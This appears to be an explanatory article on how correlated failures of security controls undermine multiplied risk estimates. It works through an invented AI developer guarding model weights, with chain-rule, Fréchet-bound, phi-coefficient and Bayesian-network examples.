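# Bayesian networks and correlated failure of security controls in cyber risk estimates

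## Layered security at AI developers and the practice of multiplying probabilities

A cyber risk estimate gives the probability that an attack on an organization will succeed, or the size of the loss that would follow. Most organizations rely on several security controls, which are measures meant to stop, slow or detect an attacker, such as sign-in checks, approval rules and limits on outgoing data. Controls form a layered defense, or defense in depth, when an attacker must defeat several of them to reach the target. The simplest way to estimate the strength of a layered defense is to multiply the failure probabilities of its controls. The result is correct only if the controls fail independently, and often they do not, because one stolen credential, design flaw or dishonest employee can weaken several at once. One way to include such a shared cause in the calculation is to use a Bayesian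 network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it.

Companies that develop advanced AI are a good case for studying correlated failure of security controls, because much of what they have to lose is stored in model weight files.

### What an AI developer protects

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organization, focused its study of AI security on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and improvements in method that make training expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

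Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and suspend accounts, but it cannot do this with a copy on someone else's servers. In the talk *Security*, on data centers and model weights, the speaker adds that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the developer's safety training. The developer also cannot take back a leaked file. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked permanently by 2024.

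*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) deals with another kind of secret, the techniques and know-how behind the models, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A stolen technique is useful only to a thief with the computing power and staff to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. Layered defenses make most sense for weights, because the files run to terabytes and a company can keep them in a few places. A thief has to reach one of those places and then move a great deal of data out. A cap on outgoing data is one defense against this, but it does not stop an engineer from passing on a training technique from memory.

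### Five tiers of attacker

How well any control works depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Tier | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
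| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable state agencies, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

Insiders are an awkward fit for the OC3 row because they have far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but start with access that the syndicate would have to steal. RAND groups the two because defending against each costs about the same.

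### Five controls in front of the weights

Consider an imaginary AI developer that keeps its weights behind five controls. Some version of each appears among RAND's recommended measures.

- Sign-in with a second factor, such as a hardware key on top of a password. It fails when the attacker manages to sign in as an employee.
- Approval of privileged access. Staff who need to work directly with the weights must request permission, and someone else must grant it. It fails when the attacker obtains that permission.
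- Two-person approval of code releases. It fails when the attacker's own change to the software around the weights goes live.
- Monitoring. It fails when nobody notices the attack in time to stop it.
- A limit on outgoing data. It fails when the weights leave the building anyway.

The limit on outgoing data is the least familiar of these controls. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, at which rate a one-terabyte file would take about 285 years to leave. An attacker could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely and still have a usable model, so RAND advises developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one. A file one-tenth the size would still take about 28 years. An attacker would therefore realistically have to disable the limit or find a channel it does not cover. The experts RAND interviewed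 disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them an excellent safeguard with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Suppose that each of the five controls fails against a given attack with probability 0.1. This number is made up for illustration and does not describe any real company.

### From single failures to joint failure

A probability of 0.1 means that the control would fail in about one in ten of a large number of comparable attacks. This is the control's marginal failure probability, which is measured without regard to whether the other controls fail. To succeed, the thief needs joint failure, in which all the controls in question fail during the same attack.

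Calculating the probability that two controls both fail from their individual failure probabilities requires a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event among only those cases where another has happened. For example, in 1,000 attacks on the developer, sign-in might fail in 100 and access approval might also fail in 100, so approval has a marginal failure probability of 0.1. The conditional probability that approval fails, given that sign-in has failed, concerns only the 100 attacks where sign-in failed. If approval fails in 10 of those, the conditional probability is 0.1, the same as the marginal one. If it fails in 60 of them, the conditional probability is 0.6, although the marginal probability is still 0.1.

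The product rule connects these quantities. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them multiplied by the conditional probability of the other, given the one. Write S, A, R, M and L for the failures of sign-in, access approval, release approval, monitoring and the data limit, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

P(all five fail) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(R | S, A) × P(M | S, A, R) × P(L | S, A, R, M)

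This holds always, with no assumption about the controls. Anyone who simply multiplies the five marginal probabilities has made a substitution: 0.1 in place of each of the four conditional terms. Under independence, which the next section defines formally, the substitution is harmless and the result is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attack implies a low yearly risk, even for a developer that is attacked often. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If 100 such operations all targeted this developer in one year, the chance of losing the weights that year would be about 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, adding a sixth, equally effective control would cut the risk by another factor of ten.

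Testing each control separately may not expose a mistake here, because it measures marginal probabilities, and four of the five terms in the product rule are conditional. To estimate the last term, a security team would have to observe how often the data limit stops attacks that have already defeated the other four controls.

### Multiplication in the process industries

Chemical engineers have routinely multiplied failure probabilities since the 1990s, in a method called layer of protection analysis. The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, and assigns each layer of protection a probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that it does not work when needed. Suppose a fuel tank's level gauge sticks once in ten years, and two layers that should prevent an overflow fail on demand with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01. The expected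 frequency of overflow is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. The analyst compares this with the frequency that the company or regulator will tolerate.

The method gives sound estimates only if each layer has to qualify before its probability enters the product. The requirements come from IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries. GE's *LOPA workflow*, a manual for industrial software, lists them as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper, explains that a layer must be independent of the components of every other credited layer and of the components involved in the initiating event. In the tank example, an alarm that takes its reading from the stuck gauge therefore gets no credit.

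The same paper is mostly about layers that nearly qualify as independent. Engineers often find two layers that share no components but depend on the same electricity, compressed air or cooling water, or stand where one fire would reach both. An analyst whose diagram shows the layers as separate boxes might mistake them for independent.

Fuel depots in Britain had to address this issue after an overflowing petrol tank led to the explosion at Buncefield, Hertfordshire, in December 2005. A draft paper by UKOPA (2008), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, records the resulting recommendation that operators of similar sites fit an automatic system against overfilling that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge. An industry task group proposed layer of protection analysis as the common method for deciding how reliable the new systems had to be. When the authorities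 reviewed a sample of the resulting assessments, they found fundamental errors in some of them. Inconsistent handling of dependence between initiating events and protection layers has been a known weakness of such studies in the fuel storage industry. An independence test on paper therefore gives some, but evidently not complete, protection against multiplying probabilities that are not independent.

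The test is also crude because it gives a layer full credit or none, even though a partly dependent layer still provides some protection. The journal article *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, which uses a long-distance gas pipeline as its example, argues that treating such layers as independent can be too optimistic and that ignoring them is pessimistic. It proposes modeling the shared component or common cause explicitly and calculating what protection remains, and Bayesian networks serve the same purpose.

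### Estimates for AI developers

No public estimate for an AI developer appears to multiply the failure probabilities of the developer's controls. The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from applying a method used in other industries to an invented company, so it would be unfair to attribute it to a real AI company.

RAND's own approach is qualitative. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five attacker tiers, and its wording is deliberately loose, such as saying that a system at SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. RAND did ask experts to score 38 methods of attack from 1 to 5 for each tier, as a rough measure of how likely a single operation using that method would be to succeed, mostly against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND uses these scores to help decide which measures belong at which level. They are not failure rates for the controls RAND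 recommends, and RAND does not multiply them together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the framework, also call their approach qualitative. RAND's separate list of controls for model weights gives the reason for each control but no probabilities.

RAND does, however, have a test for what counts as a layer that is close to the chemical engineers' test. SL3 requires two "independent security layers", SL4 four and SL5 eight. A layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker had completely undermined all the others. Reviewers test each layer on its own, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system's security.

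Few of the five controls in the example would obviously qualify as layers. If an attacker completely undermines sign-in and can pose as any employee, they can propose a malicious change as one employee and approve it as another, which defeats two-person approval as well. RAND evidently had something like this in mind, since SL4 adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that governs access to the weights, partly to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a change overnight.

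The closest thing to a public number comes from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop. Under Dean's definition, a developer is at a given RAND level if it has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching attacker tier to steal its weights in under two months. The 95 percent applies to the defense as a whole, and Dean did not calculate it from individual controls. Dean placed companies on the scale by judgment, based partly on anonymous polls of security professionals.

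Dean's threshold is still a useful check on the multiplied figure. Two independent controls that each fail one time in ten would stop 99 percent of attacks, so any two of the five in the example would comfortably exceed the threshold. Yet Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were probably still at the second level at the end of 2024 because of the threat from insiders, assuming that around 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. This is one forecaster's opinion, and it is old by the industry's standards, but the reasoning is sound. An employee with legitimate access passes sign-in and access approval every day, so both controls fail against that attacker with a probability near 1.

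The problem is harder here than in a chemical plant, where gauges stick by accident, because an intelligent attacker can look for a component that several controls depend on. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of alarms, cameras and digital locks that all run on one power supply. A burglar who learns this will cut the power and ignore the locks. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the identity provider, the service that checks who each user is and that the other systems rely on. If one such cause can raise the failure probabilities of several of the five controls in the same attack, the 1 in 100,000 estimate could be too low.

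## Independence, correlation and the limits on joint failure

Two events are statistically independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. Knowing that one has happened then does not change the probability of the other.

Five controls fail independently only if, for every group of two, three, four or five of them, the probability that the whole group fails equals the product of the individual failure probabilities. That makes 26 equations. Uysal-Biyikoglu (2012) warns in lecture notes that events can be independent in pairs without being independent as a whole. Because the equations concern how often controls fail together, an analyst cannot infer independence from an organization chart or a system diagram.

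### Separate teams, vendors, functions and steps

Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) write that early work on fault-tolerant software used the word "independent" for the teams, for the programs they wrote and for the way those programs would fail. Only the last use has a formal definition, and independent failure does not follow from having independent teams or programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

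Buying controls from separate vendors does not guarantee that they fail independently, since two vendors may build on the same component or the same published method. In an experiment with pairs of AI agents, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, found that failures coincided less when the two agents ran different models, but that taking the second model from a different vendor did not significantly reduce the overlap further.

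Controls with different functions can also fail together. For example, an attacker with an employee's stolen account may pass the sign-in check and also avoid detection by monitoring because their activity looks normal. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied AI systems that first classified network traffic and then identified the variant of attack. On one of two datasets, errors at the two steps tended to coincide, apparently because some traffic was hard to judge at both.

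Sequence is perhaps the property most easily mistaken for independence. A thief has to sign in before asking for access to the weights, so every attacker who reaches the second control has already beaten the first. Because these attackers are not a typical sample of all attackers, putting one control after another does not make the two independent.

Even RAND's strict requirement that a layer should hold after an attacker has completely undermined all the others does not guarantee statistical independence. It rules out one mechanism, in which defeating one control makes another easier to defeat. Littlewood and Strigini criticize a similar definition, under which two methods are independent if breaking one gives no information that helps to break the other. Two controls can meet that definition and still tend to fail together, because both are easy for a skilled attacker to defeat and hard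 for an amateur.

### The chain rule is always exact

The product rule with conditional probabilities, also known as the chain rule, holds whether or not the controls are independent, and counting shows why. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks 100 get past sign-in, 60 of those also get past access approval, and 45 of those 60 get past release approval too. Then the rule gives

100/1,000 × 60/100 × 45/60 = 45/1,000

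Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the number of attacks that beat all three controls divided by the total number of attacks. The order of the controls does not affect the result. An analyst who started with release approval would have different conditional probabilities but would still get 45.

If each of the three controls has a marginal failure probability of 0.1, multiplying the marginals gives a joint failure probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of the correct 45 in 1,000. The marginals are accurate, but the multiplication rule requires conditional probabilities unless the failures are independent.

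*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems before deployment, breaks expected loss into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of the harm. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so estimating the second requires tests that start from a failure. For the five controls, this would mean testing the limit on outgoing data with testers who already have an employee's account and approved access to the weights.

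### Conditional independence and shared causes

Two events are conditionally independent given a third fact if they are independent among the cases where that fact holds. An exercise by Uysal-Biyikoglu illustrates this with two unfair coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and another that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. An observer who knows which coin it is learns nothing from past tosses about the next one. An observer who does not know starts with a 50 percent probability of tails, but should raise it to about 90 percent after four tails in a row, because the coin is then almost certainly the one that favors tails. The tosses do not influence one another, and they are dependent for the second observer only because the coin is unknown.

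A shared cause can do the same to security controls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one attack in five starts from a compromised employee laptop. In those attacks each of the five controls fails with probability 0.3, in all other attacks with probability 0.05, and within either group the controls fail independently. The marginal failure probability of each control is then

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1

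which is the same as before, so a team that tested each control separately would notice nothing. The probability that two particular controls both fail is

0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.02

or twice the 0.01 that multiplication gives. For all five, the same calculation gives about 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The dependence ratio, which is the probability of joint failure divided by the product of the marginal failure probabilities, is 2 for a pair and almost 50 for the whole defense.

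The numbers also show what goes wrong with sequence. Compromised laptops account for 20 percent of all attacks, but for 60 percent of those that get past one control and 90 percent of those that get past two. Each control in line therefore meets a worse mix of attacks than the one before it, and the five factors in the chain rule are roughly 0.1, 0.2, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.30. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In this example the first control stops nine in ten of the attacks that reach it and the fifth stops seven in ten, although the two are equally good. (A Bayesian network would represent the laptop as a variable with an arrow to each control.)

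Littlewood and Strigini give the general formula for two controls, using the case of two intrusion detection systems. They treat the systems as independent for any one specific attack. For the next attack, whose nature nobody knows in advance,

P(both miss it) = P(first misses it) × P(second misses it) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the two systems tend to miss the same attacks, but it can also be negative. A designer who chooses two detectors with complementary weaknesses might achieve a joint failure rate below the product of their individual failure rates. Independence is therefore not the best possible result, though it is often better than what a company gets.

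### The Fréchet bounds

An analyst who knows the marginal probabilities and nothing about dependence can still limit the answer. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, set out the limits, known as the Fréchet bounds. For n controls with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

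The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow these limits without some information about dependence.

An attack that defeats all the controls also defeats the best one, so the probability of joint failure cannot exceed the best control's probability of failure. If five controls each fail with probability 0.1, the upper limit is therefore 0.1. Joint failure reaches this limit if all five fail in exactly the same attacks, in which case four of them add nothing. The lower limit is the sum of the failure probabilities minus one less than the number of controls, or 0 if the result is negative. Here 0.5 − 4 is negative, so the lower limit is 0, which is reached if every attack meets at least one control that holds.

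Five controls that each fail one time in ten can fail jointly with any probability from 0 to 0.1. At the top of that range, the dependence ratio is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. The possible error grows with each control that an analyst adds to the product. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which AI safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 have a joint failure probability of 0.0000000001, or 0.1 to the tenth power, if they are independent. The Fréchet upper limit for these ten techniques is still 0.1, which is a billion times higher.

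Knowing the direction of the dependence narrows the limits a little. Ferson and colleagues suggest that components with a similar history of manufacture and repair could reasonably count as positively dependent, meaning that the failure of one never makes the failure of the other less likely. The lower limit on the probability that two such components both fail rises from 0 to the product of their failure probabilities. Li proves that the product is also the lower limit for any number of events under association, a strong form of positive dependence. If the five controls meet that condition, the probability that they all fail is at least 1 in 100,000.

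*SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered guardrails for generative AI, points out that adding layers cannot bring the probability of joint failure below the probability of a cause that defeats every control at once. If one attack in 1,000 exploits something that all five controls depend on completely, the thief succeeds in at least one attack in 1,000, and a sixth or seventh control with the same weakness would not change that.

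Srivastava recommends using the Fréchet bounds for controls unless someone has demonstrated independence. This is safe but severe, since a company with five controls gets no more credit than a company with only the best one. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that such bounds are often too wide to use. If a system works only when all four of its components work, and each is 75 percent reliable, the system's guaranteed reliability is zero. The bounds are probably most useful for measuring how much an estimate depends on the assumption of independence, which for the five controls is up to four orders of magnitude.

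### The phi coefficient

Narrowing the range takes some measure of how strongly failures go together, and for two controls the usual one is the phi coefficient. Score each attack 1 if the control failed and 0 if it held, do the same for the other control, and calculate the ordinary correlation between the two columns of scores. Phi is 0 under independence and 1 if the two controls fail in exactly the same attacks. If both have the same marginal failure probability p, then

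P(both fail) = p² + phi × p(1 − p)

If two controls each fail with probability p = 0.1 and their failures have correlation phi = 0.3, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037. This is almost four times the 0.01 that independence would give. The second control fails in 37 percent of the attacks that defeat the first.

For the same positive phi, assuming independence underestimates the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when the controls are more reliable. If two controls each fail with probability p = 0.01 and phi = 0.3, both fail with probability 0.0031, about 31 times the 0.0001 expected under independence.

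The possible range of phi depends on the failure probabilities. Ferson and colleagues work through two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, for which phi can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831. Putting −1 into the formula gives a joint probability of −0.124. If one control fails with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.01, phi cannot exceed about 0.30, even if the weaker control fails in every attack that defeats the stronger. A phi of 0.3 therefore indicates moderate dependence between two equally reliable controls, but the greatest possible dependence between these two. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that differences in failure rates can even make the less dependent of two pairs have the higher phi. The odds ratio, which they also report, avoids this problem.

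### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Suppose a security team has measured all ten pairs among its five controls and found a phi of 0.3 for each. The team still does not know how often all five fail together. The table gives two imaginary records of 1,000 attacks, with failures spread evenly over the controls.

| Controls defeated in the same attack | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
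| None | 648 | 690 |
| Exactly one | 315 | 240 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 10 |
| Exactly three | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly four | 0 | 60 |
| All five | 37 | 0 |

In both records, each control fails 100 times and each pair fails together 37 times, so every marginal probability and every phi is the same. But the thief gets the weights 37 times in the first record and never in the second, and any number in between is also possible. The ten correlation measurements narrow the range for the probability of joint failure from 0–0.1 to 0–0.037, which still includes the 1 in 100,000 figure.

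This happens because a pairwise figure counts every attack in which two given controls fail, whatever the other three do. In the first record, two controls fail together only when all five fail, while in the second they mostly fail together when four fail and the fifth holds. The ambiguity remains even when correlations are weak. Li constructs a case with three steps that each fail half the time, where phi is only 0.08 for every pair. All three steps fail together 4 percent of the time in one version and 27 percent in the other, compared with 12.5 percent under independence.

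Analysts often fill this gap by fitting a standard statistical model of dependence to the pairwise data. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example in which such a model matches every marginal and pairwise probability exactly but puts the chance that three components all work at 0.392, when the true value is 0.330. Collecting more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. They propose calculating the full range of values consistent with the measurements instead. In data from a four-stage system, adding measurements for groups of three stages to those for single stages and pairs narrowed that range by 86 percent.

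If a team knows of an actual shared cause, it can determine the probability of joint failure with fewer measurements. In the laptop example, phi is only 0.11 for each pair of controls, which a team could easily dismiss as negligible. But the frequency of the cause and each control's failure probability with and without it are enough to calculate the probability that all five fail together, which is nearly 50 times the product of their individual failure probabilities.

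### When any one success is enough

Positive correlation does not always make things worse. Suppose that a thief has five routes to the weights, such as deceiving an employee, bribing one, tampering with a supplier's software, exploiting a flaw in remote access and carrying off a disk. Each works with probability 0.1, and any one of them suffices. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one works is

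1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

If the routes are perfectly correlated, so that all of them work or none does, the probability that at least one works is 0.1. An analyst who ignores positive correlation here overstates the risk by a factor of up to four. The average number of working routes is 0.5 with or without correlation, but correlated routes tend to work at the same time, so there are fewer occasions when any route works. The Fréchet bounds on the probability that at least one route works are 0.1, the largest single probability, and 0.5, the sum of the probabilities. The probability reaches the upper bound if no two routes ever work at the same time.

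Li gives an example of two steps that each fail with probability 0.05 and have a phi of about 0.3. The probability that both fail is 6.7 times higher than under independence, while the probability that at least one fails is 15 percent lower. With three steps, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee that at least one failure becomes less likely. In one version of Li's three-step case, at least one step fails 96 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent under independence.

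The same equipment can fall under either rule, depending on what the attacker wants. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to the right addresses. An attacker has to disable all 13 to shut the service down, but might need to get into only one to corrupt its data unnoticed. An analyst therefore has to define success for the attacker before considering correlation, because that definition determines whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk.

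Theft of model weights involves both rules, because a single attack along a guarded route has to defeat every control on it, but the developer loses the weights if any one of many attacks succeeds. *Defense in Depth* (2019) considers both and finds that dependence between defenses raises the risk, dependence between attackers lowers it, and the second effect is much stronger. If 100 attacks a year each have a 1 percent chance of success, the yearly risk is 63 percent when they are independent and only 1 percent when they all succeed or fail together. The paper presents this as somewhat reassuring, because hackers form close communities and so are likely to resemble one another. But the reassurance is limited. Attacks may succeed or fail together because they all rely on the same undiscovered flaw, and if several controls share that flaw, it also raises each attack's chance of success.

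## Bayesian networks as models of shared causes

In a Bayesian network, an analyst can represent a shared cause as its own variable instead of summarizing its effects in a correlation. The compromised laptop example is a small Bayesian network.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Each variable in a Bayesian network is a node in a diagram. In a security model, a node might stand for whether a particular control fails during an attack. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node (the parent) to another (the child) if the parent's value directly changes the child's probability. The arrows must not form a loop. Wang, Neil and Fenton, in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, allow arrows to stand for either causal or purely statistical relationships. Causal arrows are more useful for modeling a shared cause because they show what would happen if someone removed it.

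Every node has a conditional probability table, with a row for each combination of its parents' values. A node without parents has a single row, which holds its marginal probability. Together the tables determine the joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible combination of values. The formula, known as the factorization, is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

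A Bayesian network's formula for the joint probability is the chain rule, except that each variable is conditional only on its parents instead of on all the variables before it. The two formulas agree if each variable is independent of its other predecessors once its parents' values are known. A missing arrow is therefore an assumption of conditional independence, and if the diagram has no arrows, the joint probability is the product of the marginal probabilities.

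Suppose that access approval and release approval both rely on the company's sign-on service to identify who is making each request. The tables might be as follows, with invented numbers.

| Sign-on service | Share of attacks | Access approval fails | Release approval fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The diagram has three nodes, with an arrow from the service to each control and none between the controls. Each control has a marginal failure probability of

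0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875

and the probability that both fail is

0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.034

Multiplying the marginals gives 0.0077, so the dependence ratio is about 4.5. Nearly all of the 0.034 comes from the 5% of attacks in which the service is compromised.

The structure also reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. Five controls and a sign-on service are six yes-or-no variables with 64 possible combinations, so an analyst who assumed nothing would need 63 numbers. With one arrow from the service to each control, the analyst needs only 11. Someone still has to decide where the arrows go, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) recommends relying on expert knowledge and additional experiments.

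Other fields use the same structure. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) models part of the mechanism that points a satellite antenna. A common cause occurs with probability 0.108 and raises the failure probability of one component from 0.019 to 0.187 and of another from 0.013 to 0.143. Both components therefore fail with probability 0.0031, about three times the product of their marginal failure probabilities. In insurance, a shared cause is usually called a common risk factor. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) describes a 2005 model by Böhme in which one such factor represents a vulnerability common to a whole portfolio of risks.

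### Reasoning from evidence

An analyst can also work backward through a network, from effects to causes. If access approval fails, the probability that the sign-on service is compromised rises from 0.05 to 0.04 / 0.0875, or 46 percent. The failure probability of release approval then rises too, from 0.0875 to

0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.05 = 0.39

although neither control affects the other. If release approval also fails, the probability of a compromised service reaches 93 percent. If it holds, the probability drops back to 15 percent. A security team could use such figures during an attack to decide whether to shut down the service.

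The network can also be used to compare improvements. Halving the share of attacks in which the service is compromised, from 0.05 to 0.025, reduces the probability of joint failure from 0.034 to 0.018. Halving the rate at which each control fails while the service is sound reduces it only to 0.033, or by 5 percent. An analyst who multiplied the marginal failure probabilities would have expected a 47 percent reduction.

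A shared cause can make joint failure less likely if it has opposite effects on its children. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) uses a locked door as an example of a factor that affects both safety and security. Locking the door keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire, so security and safety failures tend not to coincide. The diagram has the same structure as the one for the sign-on service, and only the conditional probability tables differ.

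### Noisy-OR and explaining away

A node's table doubles with every yes-or-no parent. A control that might fail for any of ten reasons would need a table with 1,024 rows, many for combinations that nobody has seen. *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* describes ways to avoid this when causes contribute to an effect independently. One is the noisy-OR table, which the paper traces to Good in 1961 and Pearl in 1988.

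Noisy-OR treats each cause that is present as having its own separate chance of producing the effect. The effect is absent only if every one of those chances comes to nothing. If cause j would produce the effect with probability pⱼ on its own, then

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pⱼ) for all causes present

The term p₀, the leak probability, covers causes that the analyst has not listed. With ten causes, a noisy-OR table needs 11 numbers instead of the 1,024 in a full table. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* gives the example of an apple tree that may grow too late in the season because of late pruning, late fertilization or a warm fall. For these three causes, a full table needs eight numbers and a noisy-OR table needs four.

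Suppose that a compromised sign-on service causes access approval to fail with probability 0.8, a bribed approver does so with probability 0.5, and some other cause does so with probability 0.05. These three invented numbers are enough to calculate every entry in the table.

| Service compromised | Approver bribed | Access approval fails |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525 |
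| Yes | No | 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.81 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.905 |

Noisy-OR is unsuitable when causes work mainly in combination. For example, one stolen account may do little against two-person approval while two defeat it, and a noisy-OR table cannot represent this.

After a failure with two possible causes, learning that one was present makes the other less likely, an effect statisticians call explaining away. Suppose that a compromised service and a bribed approver can each cause access approval to fail, and that each is present in 5 percent of attacks, independently of the other. When access approval fails, the probability of a compromised service rises from 5 to 37 percent. If investigators then learn that someone bribed the approver, that probability falls to 8 percent, because the bribe already accounts for the failure.

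The effect can mislead anyone who studies only successful attacks. Among attacks that defeat access approval, the service is compromised in 8 percent of those with a bribe and 46 percent of those without one. Attackers would look as if they were choosing one method or the other, though the two causes are independent across all attacks. Cyber data often omit failed attacks because attackers usually reveal information only about their successes, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

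### Exact and approximate inference

Inference means calculating the probabilities of interest from the tables. Exact inference adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that match the question. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and the number doubles with each new variable. Software therefore sums out the variables one at a time, keeping an intermediate table at each stage. This is fast when each node has few connections, because the intermediate tables stay small, but in a densely connected network they can grow exponentially.

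Approximate inference usually means simulation. A program draws values for the nodes without parents, then for their children, and so on until it has simulated one attack. After many repetitions, the share of simulated attacks in which all the controls fail is an estimate of the probability of joint failure. The method is easy to program but imprecise for rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, all the controls will fail in only about ten of a million simulated attacks, and chance will often move that count by three or more. Adding evidence makes the estimate less precise, because the simplest kind of simulation discards every run that doesn't match the evidence. If the evidence is that access approval failed, it discards the 91 percent of runs in which approval holds.

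Modeling financial losses requires continuous variables alongside yes-or-no ones. Wang writes in the doctoral thesis *A Bayesian-Network-Based Framework for Risk Analysis and Decision Making in Cybersecurity* that hybrid networks, which combine both, are now routinely used for prediction and diagnosis.

### Fault trees and copulas

Engineers used fault trees to combine failures before Bayesian networks existed. A fault tree traces an unwanted event, such as the theft of model weights, through AND and OR gates to basic events. When the branches under an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. But if a compromised sign-on service appears under several branches, multiplying treats that one event as several unrelated ones. The gates also follow strict logic, so the analyst has to add more events to represent a compromise that defeats a control only 80 percent of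 the time. A Bayesian network represents that 80 percent as an entry in a probability table.

Bayesian networks and fault trees can be used together. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, prefer Bayesian networks because fault trees are worse at handling shared causes and uncertain inputs, but still include fragments of fault trees in their networks.

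A copula is a function that combines the marginal distributions of several variables into a joint distribution without changing the marginals. The analyst chooses the function and the strength of the dependence, but need not name a cause. Murray and colleagues suggest copulas for cases where nobody can identify the causal relationships. For the two approval controls, a copula could reproduce the marginals of 0.0875 and the joint failure probability of 0.034 exactly. But it would contain no variable for the sign-on service, so the company could not use it to calculate the benefit of securing that service. With more than two controls, the choice of copula matters because pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the controls fail together.

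### Bayesian-network versions of FAIR

The best-known commercial method for estimating cyber risk is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. It calculates expected loss from the frequency of loss events and the size of each loss. The frequency depends on how often attackers act and on the target's vulnerability, which is the probability that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defenses. Wang and colleagues object that this structure is fixed, so an analyst cannot add a more detailed model of attacks and defenses. FAIR therefore cannot represent two controls with a common parent.

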